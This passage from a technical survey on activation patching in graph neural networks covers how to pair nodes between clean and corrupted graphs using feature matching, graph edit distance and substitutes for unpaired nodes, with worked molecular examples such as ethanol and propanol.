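| s | oxygen | 1 | carbon |

Suppose the best pairing is the one with the fewest mismatched features, and every ethanol atom must have a partner. If atom type is the only feature, c pairs with s, and a and b can pair with any two of propanol's three carbons, which gives 6 equally good pairings. Adding degree as a feature leaves 2, because a must pair with p but b can still pair with q or r. Adding the neighbours' atom types pairs b with r, since each is a carbon next to an oxygen. The only pairing with no mismatches is then a-p, b-r, c-s, which leaves q without a partner.

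This pairing differs from both of the earlier ones that counted along the chain, and it doesn't preserve bonds, since a and b share a bond but p and r don't. Linear assignment scores each pair separately, so penalising this mismatch requires edge-aware matching, which scores pairs jointly.

Larger molecules need features that describe more of the graph around each node. Colour refinement provides them by recolouring each node in every round based on its current colour and its neighbours' colours. A node's unfolding tree has the node at the root, its neighbours as children, their neighbours as grandchildren, and so on. Two nodes have the same colour after k rounds exactly when their unfolding trees of height k are identical (Bause, Permann and Kriege, 2023, *Approximating the Graph Edit Distance with Compact Neighborhood Representations*).

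One way to turn colours into costs is to count the rounds for which two nodes keep the same colour. These costs form a tree, which *Computing Optimal Assignments in Linear Time for Approximate Graph Matching* (Kriege, Giscard and colleagues, 2019) uses to solve the assignment problem in linear time. But the measure is coarse. Bause and colleagues point out that two nodes with different labels and identical neighbourhoods count as less alike than two nodes with the same label and completely different neighbourhoods. This is a serious drawback for patching, where the corruption often changes one node's label.

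Bause and colleagues instead count the edits needed to turn one tree into the other, halving the weight of an edit with each level away from the root. They also prune repeated nodes, which make unfolding trees grow very quickly. To test this distance, they used it to pair nodes in 100 random pairs of graphs from each dataset, and measured how close the resulting edits came to the minimum edit distance between the graphs. The error was much lower than with a distance based only on a node and its edges. It levelled off as the trees grew, probably because short trees already covered most of the graph.

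A researcher who doesn't want labels to influence the pairing can compare nodes by structure alone. In *NED*, Zhu, Meng and Kollios (2016) do this by comparing the nodes' unlabelled neighbourhood trees. They object to hand-picked features such as degree because nodes with different surroundings can have identical values.

*Embedding networks with the random walk first return time distribution* (Thapar, Lambiotte and Cantwell, 2025) computes how likely a random walk from each node is to return there for the first time after 2 steps, 3 steps and so on. The probability of returning after 2 steps is the average of 1/degree over the node's neighbours. This is 1 for b, 3/4 for q and r, and 1/2 for the atoms at the ends of both chains. Without atom labels, then, the method can't tell a carbon end from an oxygen end.

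The costs can also come from learned embeddings, which are vectors that a trained network assigns to nodes. Riba and colleagues train a message-passing network to place similar graphs closer together than dissimilar ones, and they compute each node's deletion and insertion costs from its surroundings instead of setting them by hand. However, the network is trained to get distances between whole graphs right, and the distance they use allows several nodes to share a nearest match. Good results on whole graphs are therefore only indirect evidence that the node costs would give a sensible pairing.

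### How often does feature matching find the right partner?

Researchers usually test matching methods on graphs whose correct pairing they know. They copy a graph, add or remove some edges, shuffle the node numbers, and count how many nodes the method pairs with their own copies. The test therefore measures identity pairing, not how well a method pairs nodes by role.

Lelarge (2025), in *Chaining 2-FWL GNNs for Combinatorial Graph Alignment*, reports results for random graphs of 500 unlabelled nodes with an average of four neighbours each. Noise of 0.1 means that the two graphs share 90% of their edges on average. The table gives the proportion of nodes that each method paired correctly:

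| Method | Noise 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features, linear assignment | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Same features, then an edge-aware search | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Features refined by feedback, linear assignment | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

At noise 0.1, the basic method gives about 130 of the 500 nodes the wrong partner. In the third row, Lelarge ranks nodes by how many of their edges the current pairing preserves, passes this ranking to another network, and recomputes all the features. The final step is still linear assignment, so the errors in the first row come mainly from the features, not the solver.

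Lelarge's networks hold a vector for every pair of nodes, so they distinguish nodes better than ordinary message passing does. Features from three standard message-passing networks did far worse, pairing only 2% to 4% of nodes correctly at noise 0.2, even with the edge-aware search. If all nodes start with the same features and have the same number of neighbours, message passing gives them all the same vector, so matching on those vectors is arbitrary.

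Hand-designed features are also sensitive to changed edges. With 5% of edges deleted, *GRASP*, which uses features from the graph's spectrum, paired 62% of nodes correctly in one real network and 43% in another. *Digraphwave* (2022) compared three kinds of embedding on a network of arXiv papers, matching each node to its nearest counterpart. All three were close to 80% accurate without noise, but only 2.6% to 8.7% accurate at a noise level of 0.1. Thapar and colleagues tested linear assignment on their random-walk features in 18 networks, most with 5% of edges removed. It was often less accurate than methods that also use edges, but always faster.

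Some of these errors are unavoidable. In a co-authorship network that Lelarge tested, 48% of nodes have exactly the same neighbours as another node, which limits the expected accuracy of any method that uses only the graph's structure to 71%.

These figures probably understate what is possible for molecules, because most of the tests had no node labels. In *Attributed Network Alignment* (2026), a method that used both node features and edges consistently outperformed methods that used edges alone. *Perfect Recovery for Random Geometric Graph Matching with Shallow Graph Neural Networks* (2024) matched graphs of 4,000 nodes with noisy features. Passing the features through a shallow graph network before solving the assignment problem produced fewer errors than using a linear model, especially when the noise was large.

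If the experimenter made the corrupted graph by editing the clean one, the edit log gives the correct pairs, so there is no reason to accept even a few per cent of errors from feature matching. Feature matching is useful mainly for graphs with separate origins, which usually have no known pairing to check the matches against.

### Matching on activations erases the effect

The network under study already computes a detailed vector for every node, and these activations could serve as the matching features, with each pair scored by the distance between h_l(v) and h'_l(w). That distance is also the size of the change that the patch makes. The solver would therefore select the pairing under which patching changes the activations as little as possible, and the experimenter would measure the effects of changes that the pairing had already minimized.

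Consider a node u whose only neighbour is v. In the clean run they hold 4 and 6, and the corruption turns these values into 6 and 4. Let the output be u's value after one more toy layer, which is twice its own value plus v's:

| Pairing | Matching cost | Effect of noising u | Effect of noising v | Output with both patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each node with itself | 2 + 2 = 4 | +4 | −2 | 16 |
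| By activation | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The clean output is 2×4 + 6 = 14, and the corrupted output is 2×6 + 4 = 16. Identity pairing recovers the whole difference. Activation matching pairs the nodes crosswise, so every patch replaces a value with an equal one, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the corruption doesn't act through this layer.

The attribution score that He and colleagues use has the same weakness, because it depends on the same differences between activations. If the slopes of the output here, 2 for u and 1 for v, replace the loss gradient, the average over the two nodes is (2×2 − 2×1)/2 = 1 under identity pairing and 0 under activation matching.

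Choosing the pairing from the input graphs alone avoids this circularity, but effects are still lost. Suppose v and w have identical unfolding trees of height l, including any edge features. Their input activations are equal, and each layer combines equal values in the same way, so by induction h_l(v) = h'_l(w) in any message-passing network that has no other inputs. Patching between v and w at layer l or earlier therefore has no effect. This is true even in an untrained network, so the result is not evidence about what the network has learned.

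For example, the pairing a-p, b-r, c-s matches each atom and its neighbours exactly, which amounts to matching trees of height 1. After the first toy layer, each atom holds the same value as its partner, so no patch at that layer changes anything, even though the molecules' outputs differ (44 and 60).

Values after the second layer depend on atoms two bonds away. At this layer, noising a changes its value from 11 to 10, noising b changes its value from 18 to 19, and the value at c stays at 15. The two changes cancel in the sum, so patching all three atoms still gives 44. The missing 16 is the value at q, the atom without a partner.

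Larger neighbourhoods thus make the pairing more reliable but leave fewer layers to test. If the features cover nodes up to k steps away, patching between exact matches can have an effect only after layer k, and any effect there comes from differences more than k steps away. Even if nodes are matched on labels alone, patching the input label between two nodes with the same label does nothing. Partial matches can still show effects at earlier layers, but the solver selects them for being similar, so a small effect is weak evidence that the layer doesn't matter.

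## What does graph edit distance add, and when does it mislead?

Feature matching paired ethanol's nodes a and b, which share a bond, with propanol's nodes p and r, which do not. Graph edit distance accounts for such broken bonds. It assigns a penalty to each node or edge change and finds the smallest total penalty for turning one graph into another. The set of changes with that total also gives a pairing. No published patching experiment appears to pair nodes by edit distance, so the claims below about patching again rest on derivation and worked examples.

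### How a pairing fixes an edit path

An edit operation inserts, deletes or relabels a single node or edge, and each operation has a cost. An edit path is a sequence of operations that turns the clean graph into the corrupted one. It can delete a node only after deleting the node's edges, and it can insert an edge only between nodes that already exist. The cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its operations, and the graph edit distance is the lowest cost of any path. In the examples here, every operation costs 1.

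A pairing f determines an edit path as follows:

1. Delete each clean node whose partner is "none", along with its edges.
2. Go through the remaining clean edges. If an edge joins u and v, and the corrupted graph has an edge between f(u) and f(v), keep it, relabelling it if necessary (the bond types may differ, for example). Otherwise delete it.
3. Relabel each remaining node whose label differs from its partner's.
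4. Insert the corrupted nodes that have no partner, then any corrupted edges that are still missing.

Bougleux, Brun and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Quadratic Assignment Formulation of the Graph Edit Distance* that pairings and edit paths correspond one to one, if we ignore the order of operations and exclude paths that delete something and then reinsert it. The 73 pairings between ethanol and propanol therefore give 73 edit paths, and finding the minimum-cost path amounts to finding the minimum-cost pairing.

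The cost is easy to count. Suppose the clean graph has n nodes and e edges, the corrupted graph has m nodes and e′ edges, and the edges have no labels. If a pairing has j pairs, keeps k edges and relabels t nodes, then

cost = (n + m − 2j) + (e + e′ − 2k) + t

Ethanol has three atoms and two bonds, and propanol has four atoms and three bonds. If every ethanol atom has a partner, the cost is 6 − 2k + t, where k is the number of bonds kept and t is the number of atoms that change element. Pairing atoms from the oxygen end (a-q, b-r, c-s) keeps both bonds and costs 2, for inserting p and its bond to q. Pairing from the carbon end (a-p, b-q, c-r) also keeps both bonds but turns the oxygen into a carbon, so it costs 3. The feature pairing (a-p, b-r, c-s) keeps only one bond and costs 4. Since the molecules differ by one atom and one bond, no edit path can cost less than 2, so the graph edit distance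 is 2.

If insertions and deletions have different costs, the edit distance from ethanol to propanol can differ from the distance back. *Graph Edit Distance with General Costs Using Neural Set Divergence* (Jain, Roy and colleagues, 2024) proves that the lowest-cost pairing is still the same in both directions, as long as each type of operation has a fixed cost. Noising and denoising can therefore use the same pairing.

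### Why edges make the problem hard

Once edges count, the cost of pairing v with w depends on the other pairs, so the assignment problem is no longer linear. Let z(v, w) be 1 if the pairing matches v with w, and 0 otherwise. The number of kept edges is

k = sum of z(u, w) × z(v, w′)

over all clean edges u-v and all corrupted edges w-w′, taking each corrupted edge in both directions. Every term multiplies two unknowns, which makes this a quadratic assignment problem. The Hungarian algorithm can't solve it, because it needs a fixed table of costs, and here the cost of each pair changes with its neighbours' partners.

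Computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all graphs. Bougleux and colleagues note that the problem is also APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer arbitrarily close to the minimum.

Exact solvers mostly use A* search, which builds pairings one node at a time. For each partial pairing, the solver adds the cost so far to a lower bound on the remaining cost, and it always extends the one with the smallest sum. Once the pairing with the smallest sum is complete, no unfinished pairing can lead to a lower cost. Suppose a solver has paired a with p and b with r. This loses the bond between a and b, so k can be at most 1 and the final cost must be at least 4. With a good enough lower bound, the solver will complete the pairing that costs 2 without returning to this one.

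The number of partial pairings still grows exponentially with the size of the graphs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffGED*, put the practical limit at about 16 nodes, but a benchmark from October 2026 includes graphs with up to 71. To build it, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generalization of Neural Graph Edit Distance Models*, ran an A* solver for up to 300 seconds per pair. They collected 1,903,452 exact distances, each with an optimal pairing, from 11 collections of molecules, proteins, social networks and computer programs.

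Graph size still limits how many exact edit distances are available. The 1,488 molecules in the AIDS collection have a median of 11 atoms and form 1,106,328 pairs. The benchmark has exact distances for all but three of those pairs. In BZR, where the median is 35 atoms, it has exact distances for 37,781 of 81,406 pairs, or 46%.

Patching experiments should be easier, because their two graphs usually differ by only a few edits. Once a solver has an edit path of cost 3, it can discard every partial pairing whose lower bound is 3 or more. An exact solver is therefore worth trying before an approximate one for molecules with a few dozen atoms.

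### What the approximations return

The usual shortcut is the bipartite approximation. It gives each pair of nodes a mismatch score that reflects their surrounding edges, solves the linear assignment problem, and adds up the edits that the resulting pairing requires. These edits turn one graph into the other, so their total is an upper bound on the distance. For example, the feature pairing of ethanol and propanol gives an upper bound of 4, but the distance is 2.

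Bougleux and colleagues report that describing more of each node's surroundings reduces the overestimate only slightly. Their own method keeps the quadratic cost and works iteratively. Each iteration approximates the cost linearly around the current solution, solves the resulting assignment problem and moves towards the answer. In their experiments, this generally came closer to the true distance than the bipartite approximation did.

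The errors can be as large as the distances. In the AIDS collection, where the median distance is 10, Liu and colleagues found that the Hungarian approximation was off by 9.2 edits on average. FGWAlign was off by 1.7. It uses optimal transport, which can match a node partially to several others before choosing one. In COX2, a collection of larger molecules with a median distance of 16, the Hungarian approximation was off by 40.3 edits on average and FGWAlign by 10.5.

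Learned matchers replace hand-set costs with a neural network that scores how well each clean node matches each corrupted node. One of them, GEDGNN, uses k-best matching, which takes the k pairings with the highest total scores, works out the edit path for each and keeps the shortest. Huang and colleagues object that because all k pairings come from the same table of scores, they tend to resemble one another and may all be poor if the table is biased.

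DiffGED, Huang and colleagues' method, starts from 100 random tables instead. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step, refines each table separately, and DiffGED takes one pairing from each. In *Towards Unsupervised Training of Matching-based Graph Edit Distance Solver via Preference-aware GAN*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) train the same kind of model without solved examples. Their system, GEDRanker, uses a second network that learns to rank pairings with shorter edit paths higher.

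The table shows how often each method found the exact distance in their tests, on graphs of at most ten nodes:

| Method | AIDS700 (molecules) | Linux (unlabelled graphs) |
|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| GEDGNN, k-best matching | 52.5% | 96.6% |
| GEDRanker | 92.6% | 99.5% |
| DiffGED | 98% | 100% |

In these tests, the learned methods were trained on graphs from the same collection they were tested on. Liu and colleagues trained 20 methods on one collection at a time and tested them on all 11. Of the 20, 18 had a lower median error than the best approximation on the collection they were trained on, but none did on other collections. GMN-match had the lowest error on other collections, at about 1.62 times the error of the best approximation.

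"Best approximation" here means whichever of four conventional methods came closest to the exact distance for each pair. If all four return real edit paths, the closest is the shortest, so a researcher with an unusual set of graphs should probably run all four and take the shortest path rather than download a trained model. A researcher who can solve some pairs exactly could instead train an existing model further on those pairs. Liu and colleagues did this with models trained on several collections, using 100 solved pairs from a new one, and reduced error by a median of 42.9% compared with training on those 100 pairs alone.

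But patching needs a correct pairing, and the benchmark measures only the distance. Twelve of the 20 methods, including the two that transferred best, predict the distance without pairing any nodes. The benchmark's graphs also differ from each other much more than a clean graph and its corrupted version would. The median distance ranges from 10 edits in AIDS to 28 in DHFR, another collection of molecules.

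One dataset that Huang and colleagues used for DiffGED is closer to patching. For the larger graphs in IMDB, a set of social networks, they made test pairs by applying 1 to 10 random edits to a graph. DiffGED's distance matched the reference value for 94.6% of all IMDB test pairs, but for only 83% when the model was trained without such edited graphs.

### The cheapest path may not be the one taken

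An exact solver can also return the wrong pairing. Suppose an experimenter made propanol from ethanol by inserting a carbon between b and c. The edit log lists four operations: delete the bond between b and c, insert the new carbon r, bond it to b, and bond it to c. Atoms a, b and c become p, q and s. The minimum edit path instead adds the new carbon next to a, at the far end of the chain. The feature pairing implies a third history, in which the new carbon went between a and b. All three histories produce propanol, so we can't tell from the finished molecules which one took place.

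| Pairing | Edits | Changes at a, b, c after layer 1 | Changes at a, b, c after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest path (a-q, b-r, c-s) | 2 | +1, 0, 0 | +5, +1, 0 |
| Features (a-p, b-r, c-s) | 4 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, +1, 0 |
| Edit log (a-p, b-q, c-s) | 4 | 0, −1, 0 | −1, −2, 0 |

Noising all three atoms after layer 1 raises ethanol's output from 44 to 47 with the optimal edit path, leaves it at 44 with the feature pairing, and lowers it to 40 with the edit log. After layer 2, the outputs are 50, 44 and 41, respectively. A researcher who relied on the optimal edit path would attribute the layer-1 effect to the wrong atom and get its sign wrong.

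Adjusting the costs does not make the logged path the cheapest. Both the logged path and the cheapest path insert one carbon and relabel nothing, but the logged path also deletes a bond and inserts an extra one. It therefore costs more as long as all bonds cost the same to insert or delete and that cost is above zero.

The distance can be zero even when the experimenter has made several changes. Suppose the experimenter starts with a path of four identical nodes, 1-2-3-4, deletes node 1 and its edge, then attaches a new node 5 to node 4. That takes four edits, but the result, 2-3-4-5, is another path of four identical nodes. The two graphs differ only in their numbering, so the distance is 0.

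Two pairings have zero cost. One shifts each node by one place, so that 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 5. The other is its mirror image. Both match nodes whose surroundings are identical at any distance, so patching has no effect at any layer of a message-passing network.

The edit log instead pairs nodes 2, 3 and 4 with themselves. If every node starts at 1, the first toy layer gives node 2 a value of 4 in the clean graph, where it has two neighbours, and 3 in the corrupted graph, where it is at the end. Node 4 changes from 3 to 4. A zero-cost pairing hides these changes, which matter if the experiment is about how the network processes node 2. If the experiment is about roles, the shifted pairing is right because it matches ends with ends and middles with middles.

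The same thing happens to a lesser degree in other graphs. As with identity pairing, two paired nodes can have different activations after layer l only if they are within l steps of an edit, so an edit path with fewer edits tends to leave fewer places where a patch can have an effect.

Researchers who study edit distance often make large test pairs by applying a known number of edits to a graph. Tüzen, Langseth and Nørvåg (2026) explain in *Scaling Graph Similarity Learning with Graph Neural Networks* that this number is only an upper bound on the distance, because a shorter path may exist. Edit-distance researchers therefore use the log of applied edits as an imperfect substitute for the shortest path, whereas a patching experiment on particular nodes needs the log itself, which the shortest path may not match.

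Anyone who builds a corrupted graph by hand should therefore keep the edit log and take the pairing from it. Like feature matching, edit distance is useful mainly for graphs that were built separately. For those graphs, it helps by favouring pairings that keep neighbours together, and the edit path shows exactly which differences the pairing assumes.

### Several cheapest paths

Two graphs can have more than one optimal edit path between them. In the DiffGED study, Huang and colleagues counted the distinct optimal paths each method found in 100 attempts per pair of graphs. On average, DiffGED found multiple paths per pair, while k-best matching from a single table found only a few.

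Some of these ties arise because a graph has symmetric nodes, but others do not. For example, without hydrogens, ethanol is the chain C-C-O and 2-methoxyethanol is the chain C-O-C-C-O. If the atoms of the longer chain are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, ethanol's C-C-O fits onto atoms 3, 4 and 5 or onto atoms 4, 3 and 2. Both pairings require inserting two atoms and two bonds, for an edit cost of 4, which is the minimum possible. Neither chain has any symmetry, and the pairings differ chemically. The first matches ethanol's oxygen with the oxygen of another alcohol group, and the second matches it with an ether oxygen.

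After the first toy layer, atoms 1 to 5 hold 4, 6, 5, 5 and 5, and ethanol's oxygen, c, holds 5. If c is paired with atom 5, noising c changes nothing. If it is paired with atom 2, the patch raises c by 1 and the final output by 3. Whether ethanol's oxygen appears to matter at this layer depends on which of two pairings tied on edit distance the solver happens to return.

To find all the optimal pairings, a researcher can continue an exact search until the lower bound for every unfinished pairing exceeds the graph edit distance. The benchmark from Liu and colleagues stores one pairing per pair of graphs, so anyone who used it to test pairings directly would have to avoid marking an equally good alternative as an error.

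### Edges whose partners contradict the nodes

If a network holds activations for edges, a learned matcher that aligns nodes and edges separately can pair those edges wrongly. Jain and colleagues give an example in which the true edit path has six edits: two node insertions, one edge deletion and three edge insertions. Matching edges independently of nodes lowers the apparent distance to four, with two node insertions and two edge insertions, but no sequence of four edits turns one graph into the other.

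GraphEdX, the model that Jain and colleagues propose, avoids this by computing the edge alignment from the node alignment, as the protein-folding experiments did for pairs of residues. If the edges were aligned separately, a patch could give an edge the activation from between two nodes that are not matched to its endpoints.

A low error in the predicted distance does not rule out this fault. Jain and colleagues also tested versions of GraphEdX that learned the two alignments separately, with a penalty for disagreement. In two of six comparisons, one of these versions predicted distances more accurately than GraphEdX itself, even though its design allowed contradictory alignments.

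### Maximum common substructure

Chemists often align molecules by their maximum common substructure, the largest piece that both contain. Tüzen and colleagues define a version of this as the largest set of nodes in one graph whose connections to each other exactly match those of a set in the other graph. Finding it is also NP-hard.

Bougleux and colleagues note that, with suitable costs, computing the edit distance is equivalent to finding this substructure. For instance, let each unpaired atom cost 1, let its bonds cost nothing, and forbid any mismatch between paired atoms or the bonds that join them. Then

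distance = n + m − 2 × (number of atoms in the maximum common substructure)

The common substructure of ethanol and propanol is all of ethanol, which fits onto propanol only at q, r and s. This gives the same pairing as the optimal edit path, and it is equally wrong if the new carbon went between b and c.

Forbidding mismatches causes the same problem as a low threshold in feature matching. If ethanol's oxygen becomes a carbon, giving propane, the changed atom again has no partner. The molecules share only C-C, which fits onto propane in four ways. With unit costs, edit distance pairs all three atoms in place and relabels one. Some programs avoid the problem with an option to ignore elements and compare only bonds.

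The software can also hide ties. RDKit, a widely used chemistry library, returns the common substructure as a pattern, and the user searches for that pattern in each molecule to find which atoms correspond. One search function returns only the first match. Another returns a list but by default leaves out matches that use the same atoms in a different order, so it reports two of the four ways of placing C-C in propane. A patching experiment needs all four, because the order determines which atom supplies values to which.

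The pattern C-C-O matches 2-methoxyethanol in two ways that use different atoms, and a script that takes the first match doesn't report the other. Which match comes first can depend on the order of the atoms in the file. If it does, the pairing and the measured effect of noising ethanol's oxygen also depend on file order, as they did when the software copied activations by row number.

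## What is done with nodes and edges that have no partner?

The optimal edit path between ethanol and propanol pairs a with q, b with r and c with s. It leaves p, the carbon at the far end of propanol, without a partner. In noising, propanol is the source, and ethanol has no node to receive the activation at p. In denoising, propanol is the destination, and there is no clean activation to write into p. No published patching experiment on graph networks appears to have dealt with an inserted or deleted node, so the comparisons of substitute values below are based on derivation and worked examples.

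### When the source has the extra node

Noising all of ethanol's atoms after layer 1 raises the output only from 44 to 47, while propanol's output is 60. The missing 13 is p's final value of 10 plus the message of 3 that p sends to q in layer 2.

Part of p's influence does get across. After layer 1, q holds 4 instead of 3 because it has already received one message from p, and the patch copies that 4 into a. The later the patch, the more of p's influence its neighbours have absorbed:

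| Noising a, b and c | Output | Shortfall from propanol's 60 |
|---|---|---|
| At the input | 44 | 16 |
| After layer 1 | 47 | 13 |
| After layer 2 | 50 | 10 |

Patching never transfers the last 10, because the graph-level sum includes p's own value and ethanol has no atom to hold it. If the output were read from a single paired atom instead, a patch after the last layer would leave no shortfall.

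A small effect from noising could therefore mean that the network's output depends little on the difference between the molecules, or that the difference lies mostly in the atom the patch left out. Patching every paired node at once and reporting the remaining gap shows how much of the difference in output these patches can't reproduce.

### When the destination has the extra node

Denoising after layer 1 writes 3, 5 and 5 into q, r and s. The experimenter must then decide what to do with p, which holds 3 in the corrupted run. In the table, "recovery" is the share of the gap between propanol's 60 and ethanol's 44 that the intervention closes.

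| Treatment of p after layer 1 | Output without the patch | Output with the patch | q after layer 2, with the patch | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it at 3 | 60 | 56 | 14 | 0.25 |
| Set it to 0 | 51 | 47 | 11 | 0.81 |
| Set it to the mean for carbons, 4 | 63 | 59 | 15 | 0.06 |
| Copy b's value, 5 | 66 | 62 | 16 | −0.13 |
| Remove p and its messages | 47 | 44 | 11 | 1.00 |

The paired atoms receive the same three values in every row, but recovery ranges from slightly negative to complete depending on how the unpaired nodes and edges are treated. The treatments measure different effects, so their recovery scores are not interchangeable.

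Leaving the extra node p unpatched lets us measure what the paired nodes contribute. It avoids inventing a value for p, but p still sends q a message that a never receives in ethanol.

Setting p to zero shows what happens if its activation vanishes at one layer while the node stays in the graph. After layer 2, q, r and s hold 11, 18 and 15, the same values as a, b and c in ethanol. The extra 3 in the output comes from p, whose value the second layer recomputes using q's message (2×0 + 3). If there were a third layer, p would send that 3 back to q, which would then hold 43 where a holds 40. An experimenter who wants to keep p at zero therefore has to zero it again after every layer.

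Using the mean shows what happens if the extra atom is present but has only the activation of an average carbon. In this example, the carbons in either molecule average 4. In a real experiment, the average should be taken over many graphs, separately for each layer and node type.

Resampling copies an activation from a real node that resembles p, to show what would happen if another plausible atom were in its place. With a as the donor, p gets 3 and nothing changes, but with b, recovery turns negative. The result of one draw can depend more on the donor than on p, so it is better to average the output over many draws. The average over a and b is 59, which matches the output from the mean value only because the toy network is linear. If the next layer computed ReLU(x − 4), the mean value of 4 would give 0, while draws of 3 and 5 would give 0 and 1, an average of 0.5.

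Removal shows what the paired nodes do when the extra node is absent for the rest of the run. It reproduces ethanol's 44 because the remaining atoms and bonds are ethanol's. But if the experimenter also removes p before the first layer, the corrupted run is an ethanol run from the start, so every patch replaces a value with an equal one and has no effect.

Much of the apparent recovery comes from the treatment of p rather than from the patch. Zeroing p alone lowers the output from 60 to 51, and the patch lowers it only another 4. Compared with an unpatched run that treats p the same way, the patch lowers the output by 4 in every row except removal, where it lowers it by 3 because p is no longer there to pass on the change at q. The results would not agree this closely in a nonlinear network, but the unpatched control takes one extra run and separates the effect of the patch from the effect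 of how p is treated.

### Why a zero is not an absence

Zeroing p worked as well as it did because the toy layer adds its messages, and adding 0 changes nothing. If the second layer took the mean of the neighbours' values instead, q's neighbours would hold 0 and 5 after p was zeroed, giving a mean of 2.5. In ethanol, a's only neighbour holds 5, so the mean would be 5. q would then come out at 2×3 + 2.5 = 8.5, and a at 2×3 + 5 = 11. Leaving p at 3 would bring q to 10, which is closer to a's value.

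Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, work out when the two operations agree. Structural deletion takes an edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph. Message suppression keeps the edge and sets its message to zero. They prove that the results are identical if every layer meets two conditions (and the readout uses only the final node values):

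- adding zero messages never changes the aggregate;
- the weight on each remaining message does not depend on which other edges exist.

A plain sum, as in the design known as GIN, meets both. A mean fails the first condition.

GCN, another common design, fails the second. It multiplies the message from u to v by 1/√(d_u d_v), where d counts a node's neighbours plus the node itself. In propanol, q and r both have d = 3, so the messages between them get a weight of 1/3, even when p is zeroed. In ethanol, a has d = 2 and b has d = 3, so the weight is 1/√6, or about 0.41. Zeroing p therefore leaves the wrong weight on messages in both directions between q and r, and the error reaches r within one layer, although r has no bond to p.

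Zeroing a neighbour's message fails with attention for a similar reason. The network divides a total weight of 1 among a node's neighbours, and a neighbour with a zero message still receives a share of that weight.

If the network takes a minimum over neighbours, setting an unpaired node to zero can be the worst possible choice. In the distance network that He and colleagues studied, zero marks the source. If a node lies at distance 7 from the source and has an unpaired neighbour at distance 2 from it, zeroing the neighbour makes the Bellman-Ford algorithm return 2 instead of 7 for that node. The neutral value in this network is 1,000, which stands in for infinity.

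Di Mauro and colleagues' proof concerns messages, and zeroing a node's activation does not always zero its messages. Many networks compute a message with a learned function that adds a constant, so an all-zero activation still produces a nonzero message.

Di Mauro and colleagues also tested whether the distinction matters in trained networks. They used methods that explain a prediction by ranking the input graph's edges, which are usually tested by removing the top-ranked edges and measuring how much the output changes. They built one ranking with each kind of removal and tested both rankings under both kinds, on nine datasets with networks of two to five layers. The two kinds of removal agreed to within 0.00001 in all nine GIN comparisons. In 10 of the 11 usable comparisons on GCN and an attention network, the kind of removal used in the test changed how the two rankings compared. In nine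 of them, each ranking did better under the kind of removal used to build it.

This is good evidence that "we removed it" is an incomplete description of an experiment on a network with degree weights or attention. As Di Mauro and colleagues say, it doesn't show which kind of removal is right. For an unpaired node, though, the purpose of removing it usually determines which kind to use. If the aim is to make the destination graph behave like a source graph that lacks the node, structural deletion is the kind that gives the remaining messages the right weights.

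The readout raises the same problem. If the experimenter also zeroes p after the final layer, a sum readout gives 44, as it does for ethanol, but a mean readout still counts p and gives 44/4 = 11 instead of ethanol's 44/3, or about 14.7. Layers that normalise activations using statistics from the whole graph also count the zeroed node.

### Dummy nodes and masks

One way to even out the two graphs is to add a dummy, an artificial node that stands in for the missing partner. Suppose ethanol gets a dummy with no bonds and a starting value of 0. Noising can now write p's value of 3 into the dummy, which holds 6 after the second layer. The output rises to 53 instead of 47. The remaining shortfall of 7 is the sum of the message of 4 that p would have received from q and the message of 3 that p would have sent back.

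In a trained network, a dummy is rarely inert before the patch. Constants inside the layers give it a nonzero activation even if all its features are zero, and a mean readout counts it. The standard remedy is a mask, a number for each node that is 1 if the node is real and 0 if it is a dummy. The network then

- multiplies every message by the sender's mask;
- computes means, degrees and attention weights over unmasked nodes only;
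- pools only unmasked nodes into the graph-level output.

Before any patching, adding a masked dummy should leave the clean output unchanged apart from rounding error. If it doesn't, some layer is still including the dummy in its computation.

The same mask can also remove a node. Setting p's mask to 0 from the layer after the patch onwards gives the last row of the denoising table, without rebuilding the graph or renumbering its rows. Conversely, noising can unmask the dummy when it receives p's activation. But without a bond the dummy affects only the pooled output, and bonding it to node a turns the rest of the run into a run on propanol.

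### Edges without a counterpart

Some experiments patch individual messages instead of whole nodes. The message from u to v corresponds to the message from f(u) to f(v), which exists only if both nodes have partners and the other graph has an edge between those partners. An undirected edge carries a message each way, so replacing the edge requires patching both messages. Di Mauro and colleagues found that their verdicts could change depending on whether they removed single directions or whole edges.

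If only the destination graph has the edge, the source run sent nothing between those two nodes, so zero is the source's true contribution to a sum. If the layer uses a mean, degree weights or attention, the experimenter has to delete the edge for that layer instead.

If only the source graph has the edge, the destination graph has no message to overwrite. The experimenter can add the source graph's message to the total arriving at node v, which amounts to adding the edge for one layer.

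Ethanol and dimethyl ether need both operations, because the bond a-b in ethanol becomes a-c in the ether. Under identity pairing, noising all three atoms gave 46 instead of the ether's 48. Also silencing the two messages along a-b lowers the output to 38, and then adding the two along a-c raises it to 48. The intermediate output is far below those of both ethanol (44) and the ether (48) because a has no bonds at that point. An experimenter who handled only the edges present in the destination would report 38 as the result.

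Patching the total message m(v) does not require matching edges, because every paired node has a total in both runs, even if its neighbours differ. Replacing the second-layer totals along with the node values also gives 48. However, patching a total does not show which neighbour was responsible.

Patching a node's activation does not change the graph's edges, because the edge list is a separate input to every layer. An experimenter could also replace the destination's edge list with the source's in the later layers, provided that its edges join nodes that exist in the destination, but the measured effect would then combine the effects of the new activations and the new edges.

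### How language-model studies handle unequal lengths

Researchers who patch language models face a version of this problem whenever two prompts have different numbers of tokens. Recent studies have handled it in four ways.

The strictest option is to exclude the pair, as Garg and Beck did. *What's in a Name?* (2026), their study of how language models interpret drug names, matched each prompt containing a real name with three altered versions and kept only the sets in which the names and the full prompts had identical token lengths. This and a filter for signal strength left 168 sets. On graphs, the equivalent is to keep only pairs with the same number of nodes, which rules out any study of insertions and deletions. Even then, some nodes may have no sensible partner.

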